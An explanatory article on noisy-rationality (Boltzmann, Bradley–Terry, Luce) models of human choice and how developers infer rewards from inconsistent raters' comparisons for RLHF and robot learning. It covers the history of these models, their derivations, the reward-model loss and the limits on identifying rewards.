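# Noisy-rationality models of human choice: inferring preferences from inconsistent raters

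## Why models of human choice allow for mistakes

A noisy-rationality model is a formula for human choice which assumes that a person usually picks the option they value more, but makes mistakes more often when the options are close in value. For about a century, psychologists and economists have used such formulas to infer people's preferences from their choices. AI developers now do this too. They show people pairs of outputs from a system, record which output each person picks, and infer from those choices what the system should aim for.

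The people who make these choices are raters. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert describes a typical task in which two chatbots have each written a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, and the rater says which poem is better. Suppose a rater picks poem A on Monday, then sees the same pair on Thursday and picks poem B. Her attention may have slipped, or the poems may be about equally good, and neither would be unusual. As an example of noisy data, Lambert describes having to choose between two ChatGPT answers that hardly differed in content.

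### What one reversal does to an error-free model

A developer who wants to model the rater's taste looks for a reward function $r$, which gives each answer a number, its reward, for how good it is. If the rater never errs, she always picks the answer with the higher reward. Her choice of A on Monday then requires $r(A) > r(B)$, and her choice of B on Thursday requires $r(B) > r(A)$, so no reward function can fit both choices.

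The one way around this is for the developer to set the two rewards exactly equal, so that either pick counts as correct. But if the rater sees the pair a hundred times and picks A ninety-nine times, the one stray choice still forces a tie, and the developer has to conclude that the rater does not care which poem she gets. Ties also spread, because if A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. With thousands of answers and raters who disagree, the only reward function left may be one that rates nearly everything the same, which is useless for training.

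A rater's mistake does damage even when it doesn't contradict her other choices. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) shows that as the assumed error rate goes to zero, so does the probability of every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best one. So if the developer assumes the rater never errs, a single mistake rules out her true reward function, and no later evidence can bring it back.

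A probabilistic model allows the rater to sometimes pick the poem she values less. If she picks poem A over poem B with probability 0.8, the record "A on Monday, B on Thursday" has probability 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the model can easily accommodate her inconsistency. If she picks A ninety-nine times out of a hundred, the best-fitting probability is 0.99, and the model correctly ranks A far above B. Noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality, makes these probabilities depend on the gap in reward. The rater is equally likely to pick either poem when their rewards are equal, and becomes more certain to pick the better one as the gap widens. The rationality parameter, β, sets how strongly her choices follow reward. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at very large values she almost never errs.

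Under this rule, a rater's mistakes help show how much more she values one option than another. A rater who never made mistakes would reveal only the order of her preferences. A rater who picks A over B 55 times in 100, and A over C 95 times in 100, also reveals that she values B almost as much as A, and C much less. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system to raise its average reward, needs the size of these gaps as well as the order, because it has to weigh a small gain on many answers against a large loss on a few. All the information about the size of the gaps comes from how often the rater errs, so it is reliable only if errors become rarer as the gap grows.

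### From comparisons to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to train a language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it in three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Then they have the language model write new answers, score these with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

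Interfaces for collecting preferences use different rating scales. Some offer five points from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work on Claude used eight points, which left no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer. Lambert notes in the same book that developers still reduced these eight-point judgments to a record of which answer won. The winning answer may also be wrong, since raters pick the less wrong answer when both are wrong.

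The reward model is a trained function that predicts the reward of an answer from its content. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual construction as a language model with an extra output layer, which returns a single score instead of the next word. For each pair, training raises the winning answer's score relative to the losing answer's. The size of the adjustment follows the Bradley–Terry model, which is noisy rationality applied to a choice between two options. When the data contain the goldfish pair twice with opposite winners, the two adjustments work against each other and the scores end up close together. Raters never provide the scores themselves; training looks for the scores that make their recorded choices most probable under the formula.

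Developers need a reward model because reinforcement learning produces far more answers than people could read. The reward model can wrongly score answers that no rater has compared. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and describes the usual precaution, a penalty that keeps the language model from changing too much from its starting version. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs, without a separate reward model. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes the same assumption about how raters err.

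### A century of choice models

The idea that inconsistent choices follow a law came from psychology. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone proposed that the strength of the impression an option makes on a person varies from moment to moment, following a bell curve around a typical value, and that the person picks whichever option makes the stronger impression at the time. People therefore often switch between options with similar typical strengths. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler rule for paired comparisons, in which each option has a positive strength and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that strength. An option of strength 3 is thus chosen over an option of strength 1 three times in four. In 1959 the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options, deriving it from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing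 two options stay the same regardless of which other options are available.

In econometrics work published in 1974, Daniel McFadden derived the same formula from a different assumption. His chooser makes no mistakes. She always takes the option with the highest utility, but her choices look random to the analyst, who cannot observe everything that utility depends on. The goldfish rater fits both accounts. She may have wavered, as Thurstone would have it, or she may have been looking on Thursday for a poem to read to a child, and poem B really was better for that. Both explanations can produce identical choice frequencies, so a forecaster can ignore the difference. A developer who wants to know what she values needs to distinguish them, because Thursday's choice was an error under the first explanation but had an unrecorded reason under the second.

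Engineers came to the problem separately. Ghosal and colleagues trace the engineering work back to Rudolf Kalman, who in 1964 studied how to recover an objective from behaviour that is optimal for it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the idea into AI in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function an expert is maximizing by observing the expert perform a task. Early versions assumed the expert made no mistakes. By 2007 and 2008 several groups, with different motives, had begun to assume only that experts tend towards better actions, and they converged on the Boltzmann form. Researchers kept this formula when they moved from learning from demonstrations to learning from comparisons. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained systems to play Atari games using human choices between clips of play. Between 2019 and 2022 researchers applied the method to language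 models, first for tasks such as summarization and then for following instructions, and ChatGPT made it famous.

Ghosal and colleagues point out that many of these works, including Christiano's, left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for every rater and every task. Lambert and colleagues observe that the RLHF literature hardly mentions inverse reinforcement learning, although the two fields work on nearly the same problem.

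### What human comparisons are still for

Much of the reinforcement learning in 2026 involves no rater. A program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the solution or whether code passes its tests, and it returns the same score every time at almost no cost. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, but notes that they mostly can't be used for open-ended helpfulness. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly write rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria, and have another language model grade each answer against them (*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), training on checkable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of post-training, the work that follows a language model's initial training on text.

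Language models now also do much of the comparing. In *Lecture 7* of his course, Lambert calls AI feedback the default and attributes this to cost, estimating that a human preference costs between one and ten dollars or more and an AI preference less than a cent. He adds a rule of thumb from early debates, that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI data have little noise but more bias. If the rule held, it would be a reason to prefer human raters, since averaging more ratings reduces noise but not bias. But it is doubtful that human data have little bias, since Lambert's own textbook lists flattery, length and formatting among the things that sway raters.

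Human comparisons are still used for tasks that can't be checked automatically. NVIDIA's training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) has an RLHF stage as well as a stage for checkable rewards, and its RLHF reward model is built on HelpSteer3, a public collection of human preferences. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) fits a reward model to human choices between plans for repairing harm done by a software agent. *No Free Checker* (2026) describes how people in robotics compare recordings of robots at work, both to rank control programs and to train reward models. Comparisons are also used to evaluate finished systems. Arena, a company whose public site lets users vote between two chatbots' answers, reached revenue of about $100 million a year in 2026, according to Lambert's lecture.

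Sometimes the human judgment is indirect. The open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes its prompts from a well-known set of human comparisons, but it does not train on the human verdicts and uses an existing reward model for all the scoring. Any human influence on those scores comes from the data behind that reward model.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the largest developers rely on human raters. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that most providers depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, but the entry does not make clear whether the preferences came from people or from another model. Lambert says that nobody outside knows the balance between human and model preferences in the latest systems, and that leading laboratories still guard their human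 data as a competitive advantage. This secrecy suggests that they still find the data useful, but it is weak evidence of how they use it.

### Predicting choices and recovering values

*AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute) lists biased and context-sensitive judgment among the main bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Whether a choice model can cope with such judgment depends on whether the goal is to predict what raters will choose or to infer a reward that matches what they value. Developers routinely measure prediction by setting aside some of the comparisons, fitting the reward model to the rest, and counting how often it picks the same winner as the rater in the comparisons they set aside. In studies from 2020 to 2022, Lambert and colleagues found agreement of roughly 60 to 75 percent.

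The percentage of human choices that a reward model predicts does not measure how well it has captured human values. Consider a rater who picks the answer she values more seven times in ten and slips at random otherwise. Her true reward function predicts 70 percent of her choices, and no other function can do better. A hurried rater, by contrast, might always pick the longer answer because length looks like effort, although on reflection he would want the accurate one. A function that counts words predicts all his choices but captures nothing he cares about. Training a language model on that function makes its answers longer, and collecting a million more of his ratings would only reinforce the mistake.

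Lambert and colleagues chose the name "reward model" because developers use the function as a target for optimization rather than as an accurate picture of human values. In their history of the field, they also cite the economist Amartya Sen, who distinguished choice from preference in 1973. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a single utility function can represent a person's preferences if these satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). Lambert argues in his lecture that essentially none of the axioms hold for the preferences that RLHF collects, because these drift while people label, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. Noisy rationality was built to tolerate occasional circular preferences by treating one of the choices as a mistake. Drift and framing are harder for it to account for, since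 they can move many choices the same way.

Testing whether an inferred reward is right requires knowing the true reward from another source. Ghosal and colleagues know it because they set it themselves in their simulations. They then infer a reward from error-prone feedback and measure how much true reward a robot loses by acting on the inferred one. Nobody knows the true reward for goldfish poems. Inferring what raters value from their choices of poems depends on an assumption about how they err, and held-out comparisons from the same raters cannot fully check that assumption because they contain the same errors.

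## How the model turns preferences into choice probabilities

Suppose a rater chooses from a set of options $C$, and each option $c$ has a reward $r(c)$. Under noisy rationality, the probability that she picks option $c$ is

$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

The numerator converts the option's reward into a positive weight. The denominator adds up the weights of all the options in the set, which makes the probabilities sum to one. If three goldfish poems have rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and β is 1, their weights are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the rater picks them 67, 24 and 9 percent of the time.

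With only two options, the formula simplifies to

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}} = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))\big)$$

where $A \succ B$ means that the rater picks A over B, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model in the form that reward-model training uses. Lambert's textbook gets there from Bradley and Terry's original rule, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$, by writing each strength $p$ as $e^{r}$. Economists know the general formula as the logit or Luce rule, and neuroscientists call it softmax. According to Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, every logistic regression on choice data implicitly assumes it.

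If poem A is better than poem B by 1, the rater picks it 55 percent of the time at β = 0.2, 73 percent at β = 1 and 95 percent at β = 3. She would also pick it 95 percent of the time at β = 1 if the gap were 3, because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. A value of β therefore means nothing until someone fixes the unit of reward, which matters when analysts estimate β. Adding the same amount to every reward does not change these probabilities, since they depend only on the gap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore rescaled the rewards they learned from clips of Atari play to have an average of zero and a fixed spread before using them for training.

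Christiano and colleagues compare the formula to the Elo system in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. In their version, a clip's reward is the sum of the rewards at each moment in it, so either one very good moment or many slightly good ones can make a clip the more likely choice.

### Why this formula and not another

The exponential is one of many formulas that would make the better option more likely to be chosen. Researchers have given three main justifications for using it, and they rest on different assumptions.

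The oldest is Luce's choice axiom, that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. To get the formula, take any option as a yardstick and give it strength 1. Let the strength of every other option be the odds at which the rater picks it over the yardstick. The axiom carries these odds over to every larger set, so within any set the probabilities are proportional to the strengths. They also have to sum to one, so each option's probability is its strength divided by the total. (The argument needs every option to have some chance of being chosen.)

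This derivation gives each option a strength but doesn't make that strength exponential in reward. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) presents the exponential as a further assumption about how desirability grows with reward. The assumption adds no restriction if "reward" just means whatever number best fits the choices, since any positive strength can be written as $e^{\beta r}$. But it can be wrong when reward has units of its own, such as points in a game. A player's odds of choosing an option might grow in proportion to its points, and then Luce's axiom would hold but the exponential formula would be wrong.

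McFadden justifies the formula with random utility. His chooser picks the option with the highest utility, which is the option's reward plus a random amount. The formula follows if these random amounts are independent, have the same variance, and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. NYU Stern's *Discrete Choice Modeling* lists independence and equal variance as conditions for the standard model.

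The calculation is short. Measure utility so that option $c$ scores $\beta r(c) + \varepsilon$, where the noise ε falls below any value $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Let $S$ be the sum of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the options. The probability density for option $c$ scoring exactly $t$ while every other option scores less is

$$e^{\beta r(c)}\, e^{-t} \exp(-S e^{-t})$$

Integrating over all values of $t$ gives the formula $e^{\beta r(c)}/S$. In units of reward, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β. At β = 3 this is less than half of a one-point gap in reward, and at β = 0.2 it is more than six times the gap.

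Modellers choose the Gumbel distribution mainly for convenience. *The Multinomial Logit Model*, a textbook chapter, points out that it resembles the normal distribution but gives a closed formula for the choice probabilities. In reward modelling, *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) likewise treats an answer's score as a random variable instead of a fixed number, and derives the Bradley–Terry model as a special case.

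Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a justification that involves no account of how the choice comes about. They start from Herbert Simon's idea that people satisfice, meaning that they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose an analyst knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by an average of ε (here an amount of reward, not the noise above). Many patterns of choice would fit this. The principle of maximum entropy is to adopt the most random of them, since any other would build in something the analyst does not know. The analyst therefore maximizes the entropy $-\sum P(c)\log P(c)$ while holding the average reward at $\max r - \varepsilon$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

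$$\log P(c) = \beta r(c) + \text{constant}$$

which is noisy rationality again. Here β is the multiplier that enforces the constraint on average reward, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β. For two poems whose rewards differ by 1, a shortfall of 0.05 corresponds to β = 3, and one of 0.27 to β = 1. At 0.5 the person is choosing at random. Beyond that β turns negative, because she picks the worse poem more often than the better one.

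This argument fixes β for only one set of options, and using the same β for the next set is a separate assumption. A rater with β = 1 falls short of the best option's reward by 0.27 on average when the gap is 1, but by only 0.14 when the gap is 3, where she errs about 5 percent of the time. If her shortfall stayed at 0.27, she would err 9 percent of the time at the wider gap. The argument also assumes that the analyst knows nothing else about how raters choose. An analyst who knows that raters lean towards longer answers should add that as a second constraint, and the resulting formula would depend on length as well as reward.

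### Other shapes of error

Thurstone's 1927 model is also a random-utility model, with normal noise in place of Gumbel noise. If the impression each option makes has standard deviation $s$ and the two impressions vary independently, the difference between them has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$, and the rater picks A with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{r(A)-r(B)}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

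where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table compares this with the logistic curve at β = 1, with $s$ set so that the two agree at a gap of 1. The last column mixes in a constant rate of random answers.

| Reward gap | Logistic | Normal | Logistic with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 70.8% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.8% | 90.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 94.4% |
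| 10 | 99.995% | over 99.9999% | 95.0% |

When two options are close in value, the logistic and normal curves are so similar that it would take a very large number of comparisons to tell them apart. They differ when one option is much better than the other. At a gap of 10, the logistic rater errs about once in 22,000 choices and the normal rater less than once in a billion.

Neither figure is believable for a person clicking through hundreds of pairs. People misread the instructions or press the wrong key on easy pairs as well as hard ones. Christiano and colleagues assumed that the rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, arguing that raters have a constant probability of error that doesn't shrink to zero however large the gap. Half of the random answers are right, so the error rate levels off at 5 percent.

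This small change greatly reduces how much a single strange answer can distort the fitted rewards. Suppose a rater picks an answer whose reward is 10 lower than the alternative's. Under the plain formula, this choice has a probability of 1 in 22,000, and the fitting procedure will distort other rewards to make it more probable. With random answers mixed in, the probability is 1 in 20, and the procedure can treat the choice as a slip.

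A constant error rate can't replace the formula altogether, though, because a rater's choices would then show which poem she preferred but not by how much.

### Demonstrations, corrections and stop commands

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula, mostly in robotics, to behaviour that doesn't look like a choice from a list. They call this reward-rational choice. The analyst has to specify the set of options the person was choosing from, which may be implicit, and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot behaviour that has a reward. The grounding function is necessary because the reward is defined for the robot's trajectory, the path it follows over time, and not for a shove or a button press in itself.

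| What the person does | Options | Trajectory that the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two on display | The one she picks |
| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have shown | The one she shows |
| Pushes the robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The robot's planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switches the robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | The path so far, followed by standing still |

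Suppose a robot is about to carry a full coffee mug over a laptop, and a person switches it off. She could have let the robot finish its path, so pressing the button was a choice to stop it rather than let it carry on. If stopping has a reward of 0 and carrying on has a reward of −4, then at β = 1 she presses the button 98 percent of the time. If she didn't mind the route and carrying on had a reward of 2, she would press it only 12 percent of the time. The button press is therefore good evidence that she dislikes the route, and the robot can apply this to other laptops.

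When a person pushes the robot's arm, the robot must infer the whole path she wanted. Jeon and colleagues use the path that keeps the original start and end, passes through the point she pushed the arm to, and otherwise stays as close as possible to the planned path. The formula then compares this path with those that other pushes would have produced.

Verbal instructions can work the same way. A robot told "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But a person who wanted it to stay still could have said so, and a robot that models her as choosing among possible instructions can infer that she wants it to move.

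Analysts can model the same act as a choice from different sets of options. Ghosal and colleagues treat an emergency stop as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot, assuming she can see its planned path. Stopping at step 5 is then evidence that she prefers it both to stopping at step 4 and to letting the robot continue. Jeon and colleagues model a demonstration as one choice of a whole trajectory. Ghosal and colleagues instead model it as a series of separate choices of action, because nobody can choose in advance exactly how a demonstration will go when the world is partly unpredictable.

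The set may also include other kinds of feedback. If a person switches the robot off when she could have corrected it, her choice suggests that stopping it was better. Jeon and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid world with patches of lava. A robot that took the unused kind of feedback into account could rule out more reward functions than one that didn't, provided that the simulated person's choice between the two kinds depended at least partly on reward.

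All of this depends on the analyst correctly identifying the options the person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies cases where a robot's model of those options is wrong.

### When options resemble each other

Even with the right set of options, the formula goes wrong when some of them are nearly the same. Bierlaire works through the standard example, from transport research, in *Nested logit models*. A commuter can take a car or an equally fast bus, and the formula gives each a probability of 1/2. Now suppose some buses are red and others blue, and the analyst lists them separately. The three options have equal rewards, so each gets 1/3, and the predicted share of car trips drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the buses differ only in color. One would expect the car to keep its half and the buses to split the other half.

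The fault lies in independence from irrelevant alternatives, the property that Luce's axiom requires. When a commuter can choose only between a car and a red bus, the odds are even. The axiom keeps them even after a blue bus is added, so the blue bus has to draw equally from both, when in reality it would draw almost entirely from the red bus. In random-utility terms, the mistake is to assume that the noise is independent across options, because whatever puts a commuter off one bus on a given morning also puts them off the other.

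This assumption causes errors even in comparisons of two options, which matters for language models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply along a chain, so if A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A must beat C at 9 to 1. Suppose poem B is a copy of poem A with one word misspelled, and poem C is a different poem that raters like exactly as much as B. Nearly every rater will choose A over B, say at odds of 99 to 1. The model must then predict that A also beats C at 99 to 1, although fixing one typo would hardly win over a rater who prefers C. Raters consistently choose A over B because the two poems are so alike that they are easy to compare, but the model attributes that consistency to a large gap in reward.

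Econometricians deal with the buses by grouping them. In the nested logit model, the commuter first chooses between car and bus, and then, if she takes the bus, between red and blue. Each stage has its own scale parameter, which works like β. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, derives the probability of taking the car as

$$P(\text{car}) = \frac{1}{1+2^{\,\mu/\mu_b}}$$

where μ is the scale for the first stage and μ_b the scale for the choice between buses. If the two are equal, the answer is 1/3 again. As μ_b grows relative to μ, the answer rises towards the 1/2 that common sense suggests. The method requires the analyst to know the groups beforehand, which is easy with buses and hard with the movements of a robot arm, since these shade into each other without clear boundaries.

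Bobu and colleagues designed LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections) for such cases. Instead of sorting trajectories into groups, it divides the weight of each one by a measure of how crowded its surroundings are:

$$p(\xi) \propto \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{\int s(\xi, \bar{\xi})\, d\bar{\xi}}$$

Here ξ is a trajectory, $R(\xi)$ is its reward, and $s$ measures its similarity to another trajectory. Similarity is highest when two trajectories have the same features, such as their distance from an obstacle, and decreases along a bell curve as the features diverge. In the commuter example, the method halves the weight of each bus and restores the car's probability to 1/2.

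To see whether people choose this way, Bobu and colleagues asked online participants to pick a route around an obstacle on a grid. One group chose between a route on the left and an equally short one on the right, and 47.5 percent went left. A second group saw the same routes plus two more on the right. The plain formula predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, and LESS predicted no change. The actual share was 41 percent, a statistically significant difference from the plain formula's prediction but not from LESS's. However, the second group had only 37 people, so a moderate effect of the extra routes could easily have gone undetected. Participants also favoured one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted.

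The choice of formula also affects what a robot learns from a demonstration. The plain formula spreads probability over all similar paths, so the robot learns too little from a path with many close neighbours and too much from an unusual one. In simulations by Bobu and colleagues, each formula recovered the true objective better when it had also generated the demonstrations, so LESS helps only to the extent that people treat similar options as one.

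They then had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Because it is impossible to list every path the arm might take, the robot compared each demonstration with a random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions from sample to sample than the plain formula did with samples of 100 paths or fewer, but not with samples of 300. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the plain formula was more consistent. They suspect this was because a few unusual demonstrations dominated its result, but they could not tell which formula was more accurate without knowing what the participants really wanted.

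## How preferences and the noise level are inferred from choices

The choice formula gives the probability of each choice when the rewards are known. An analyst usually knows the choices but not the rewards, and can infer the rewards with Bayes' rule. The analyst gives each candidate reward function a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability of the observed choices under that function, and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

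Suppose a rater sees the same two goldfish poems four times and picks poem A three times. The analyst considers two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 or that B is better by 1, and starts from even odds. At β = 1 a rater picks the better of two such poems 73 percent of the time. Her four choices therefore have a probability of 0.73³ × 0.27 ≈ 0.105 if A is better and 0.27³ × 0.73 ≈ 0.014 if B is better. The ratio is 7.4 to 1, which raises belief in A from 50 to 88 percent. The same four choices support very different conclusions at other values of β:

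| β | How often the rater picks the better poem | Belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 3 | 95% | 99.8% |

Each choice of A multiplies the odds that A is better by $e^{\beta}$ and each choice of B divides them by the same amount, so the result depends only on how many more times A was chosen than B. A split of 51 to 49 would give the same beliefs as 3 to 1. This looks wrong because 51 to 49 suggests that the poems are about equally good, a possibility the analyst has left out.

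If we add a tie as a third hypothesis, with the same starting probability as the others, a score of 3 to 1 at β = 1 implies a 58 percent probability that A is better, 34 percent that the poems are tied and 8 percent that B is better. At β = 3, a tie becomes the most likely hypothesis at 60 percent, and the probability that A is better drops to 40 percent. A rater this reliable would pick the worse poem only once in twenty choices if the gap were 1, so one reversal in four suggests a smaller gap.

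Real applications have far more than three candidates. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most large-scale work on learning from demonstrations keeps only the best-fitting reward function. Having a probability for every candidate is more useful, because a robot can then act cautiously or ask for another demonstration where the candidates disagree. But finding these probabilities takes a lot of computation, since the usual methods have to work out the best behaviour again for every candidate they try.

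### The loss that trains reward models

Developers of language models also settle for a single reward function, the one that makes the raters' recorded choices most probable. Each record $i$ consists of a prompt $x_i$, a winning answer $y_i^+$ and a losing answer $y_i^-$. The reward model $r_\theta$ has adjustable parameters θ, and training looks for the values that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i^+) - r_\theta(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

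The logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, and the minus sign makes the loss smallest when the observed choices are most probable. Developers set β to 1, so it does not appear. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes this method as the standard fit in current alignment pipelines. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that it is logistic regression on reward differences.

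A pair adds 0.05 to the loss if the winner's score is ahead by 3, 0.69 if the scores are level, and 3.05 if the winner is behind by 3. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's in proportion to the probability that the model had given to the losing answer. Pairs that the model already predicts well therefore have little effect. For the rater who picked A three times in four, three choices widen the gap and one narrows it. These changes balance when the model predicts A 75 percent of the time, at a gap of log 3, or about 1.1.

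Developers seldom collect four judgments of the same pair, though. Reward models instead pool judgments across similar pairs, since adjusting the scores for one pair also changes the scores of answers with similar content. If raters favour the more detailed answer in three out of four pairs of a certain kind, the model can learn a moderate score gap for that kind even if nobody judged any pair twice.

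### What unlimited data cannot settle

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine its value. Rewards are not identifiable, because adding a constant to all of them leaves every choice probability unchanged. In RLHF, a different constant can be added for each prompt, as *From Approximation to Emergence* shows, because raters only compare answers to the same prompt. So if a reward model scores a goldfish poem at 4 and an explanation of tax law at 1, the comparisons are not evidence that the poem is the better answer.

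The same problem arises within a prompt if raters compare A only with B, and C only with D. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) identify two factors that determine how much data a reward model needs, which are how well the comparisons connect the responses and the size of the gaps.

Choices also don't determine the unit of reward, because β and the gap enter the formula only as a product. If a rater picks one option 73 percent of the time, the gap could be 1 with β = 1 or 5 with β = 0.2, and collecting more choices would not show which is right. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes this as the inability to distinguish a highly rational player in a low-stakes game from a highly irrational one in a high-stakes game.

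To separate β from the rewards, an analyst has to estimate β from another source. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) concludes that this requires a calibration reward, meaning a task where the analyst already knows how good each option is. The analyst can then divide the product of β and the rewards by the estimate of β to get the rewards. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses this method for raters of unknown rationality.

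Most RLHF developers let the scale of the reward model's scores absorb β instead of estimating it separately. In the simulations of *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), the artificial raters chose with β = 20 while the learning procedure assumed β = 1. If the size of the learned rewards isn't constrained, they can be twenty times too large and still predict exactly the same choices.

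A wrong β can be harmless, but only if a single β applies to all the data and nothing else fixes the scale of the rewards. The inferred rewards can then be larger or smaller to compensate, which isn't possible if the analyst has restricted their size in advance. Rescaling the rewards also can't compensate for several values of β at once, which is a problem when some raters, tasks or kinds of feedback are noisier than others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) therefore proposes a different β for each comparison, based on how reliable the comparison is likely to be.

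The scale of the rewards also matters when developers later train the language model. They weigh the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting version, and doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that when the reward is weighted heavily, even a small difference in reward between two answers can greatly change how often the language model produces each.

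If β is known, the gap in reward between A and B is the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B, divided by β. According to *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), unlimited comparisons of complete sequences of events determine each sequence's total reward up to one constant, provided that β is known and the rater sees everything that happens. These totals are enough to work out the best behaviour, although they may not determine how the reward is divided among moments in a sequence.

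Even if β is known, demonstrations don't fully determine the reward, as *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves. For example, a robot that gains 5 points on entering a room and loses them on leaving has no new reason to go in or stay out (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less), so its behavior can't show whether its reward includes those points. Demonstrations also can't distinguish between rewards that have the same average over chance outcomes. If a robot slips on half its steps, a reward of 1 for every step and a reward of 2 for every slip lead to the same choices, because both average 1 per step. They would lead to different choices if someone dried the floor and the robot slipped less often. A person could reveal which reward was right by comparing a recording of a slip with one of a steady step.

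### Why mistakes carry information

If the rater picks A over B all four times, every training update widens the estimated gap between their rewards. Her choices have a probability of 29 percent if the gap is 1, 82 percent if it is 3 and 99.98 percent if it is 10. A larger gap always fits better, so no finite gap fits best. The four choices show that she prefers A and make a very small gap less likely, but they don't put an upper limit on it. In practice, a finite estimate depends on other information, such as a prior that favours moderate rewards or similar pairs in which the other answer won.

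Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version of this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They consider people who are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer tries to infer the viewer's rewards from her choices, without seeing how much she enjoyed each film.

Suppose first that the viewer has no regret in the technical sense that the average amount by which her choices fall short of the best single option shrinks towards zero over time. A viewer who picks a thriller every night meets this condition if thrillers are worth 1 and all other genres 0, but also if all genres are equally good. She behaves identically in both cases, so the observer's guess must be far from the truth in at least one of them, and observing more nights will not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues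 conclude that no method can guarantee that the average error in the inferred rewards will shrink to zero.

However, the observer can easily infer the viewer's favourite by guessing that it is whichever option she picked last. With rewards between 0 and 1, acting on these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the limit on the viewer's own losses. But knowing only her favourite is of little use when it is unavailable, or when a system has to decide how much of one good thing to give up for another.

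The result changes if the viewer is noisily rational and her own estimates of the rewards gradually become accurate. The observer can then calculate the reward of each option $a$ from the share $p(a)$ of choices that went to it:

$$R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log p(a) - \text{average of } \log p \text{ over all options}\Big) + \text{constant}$$

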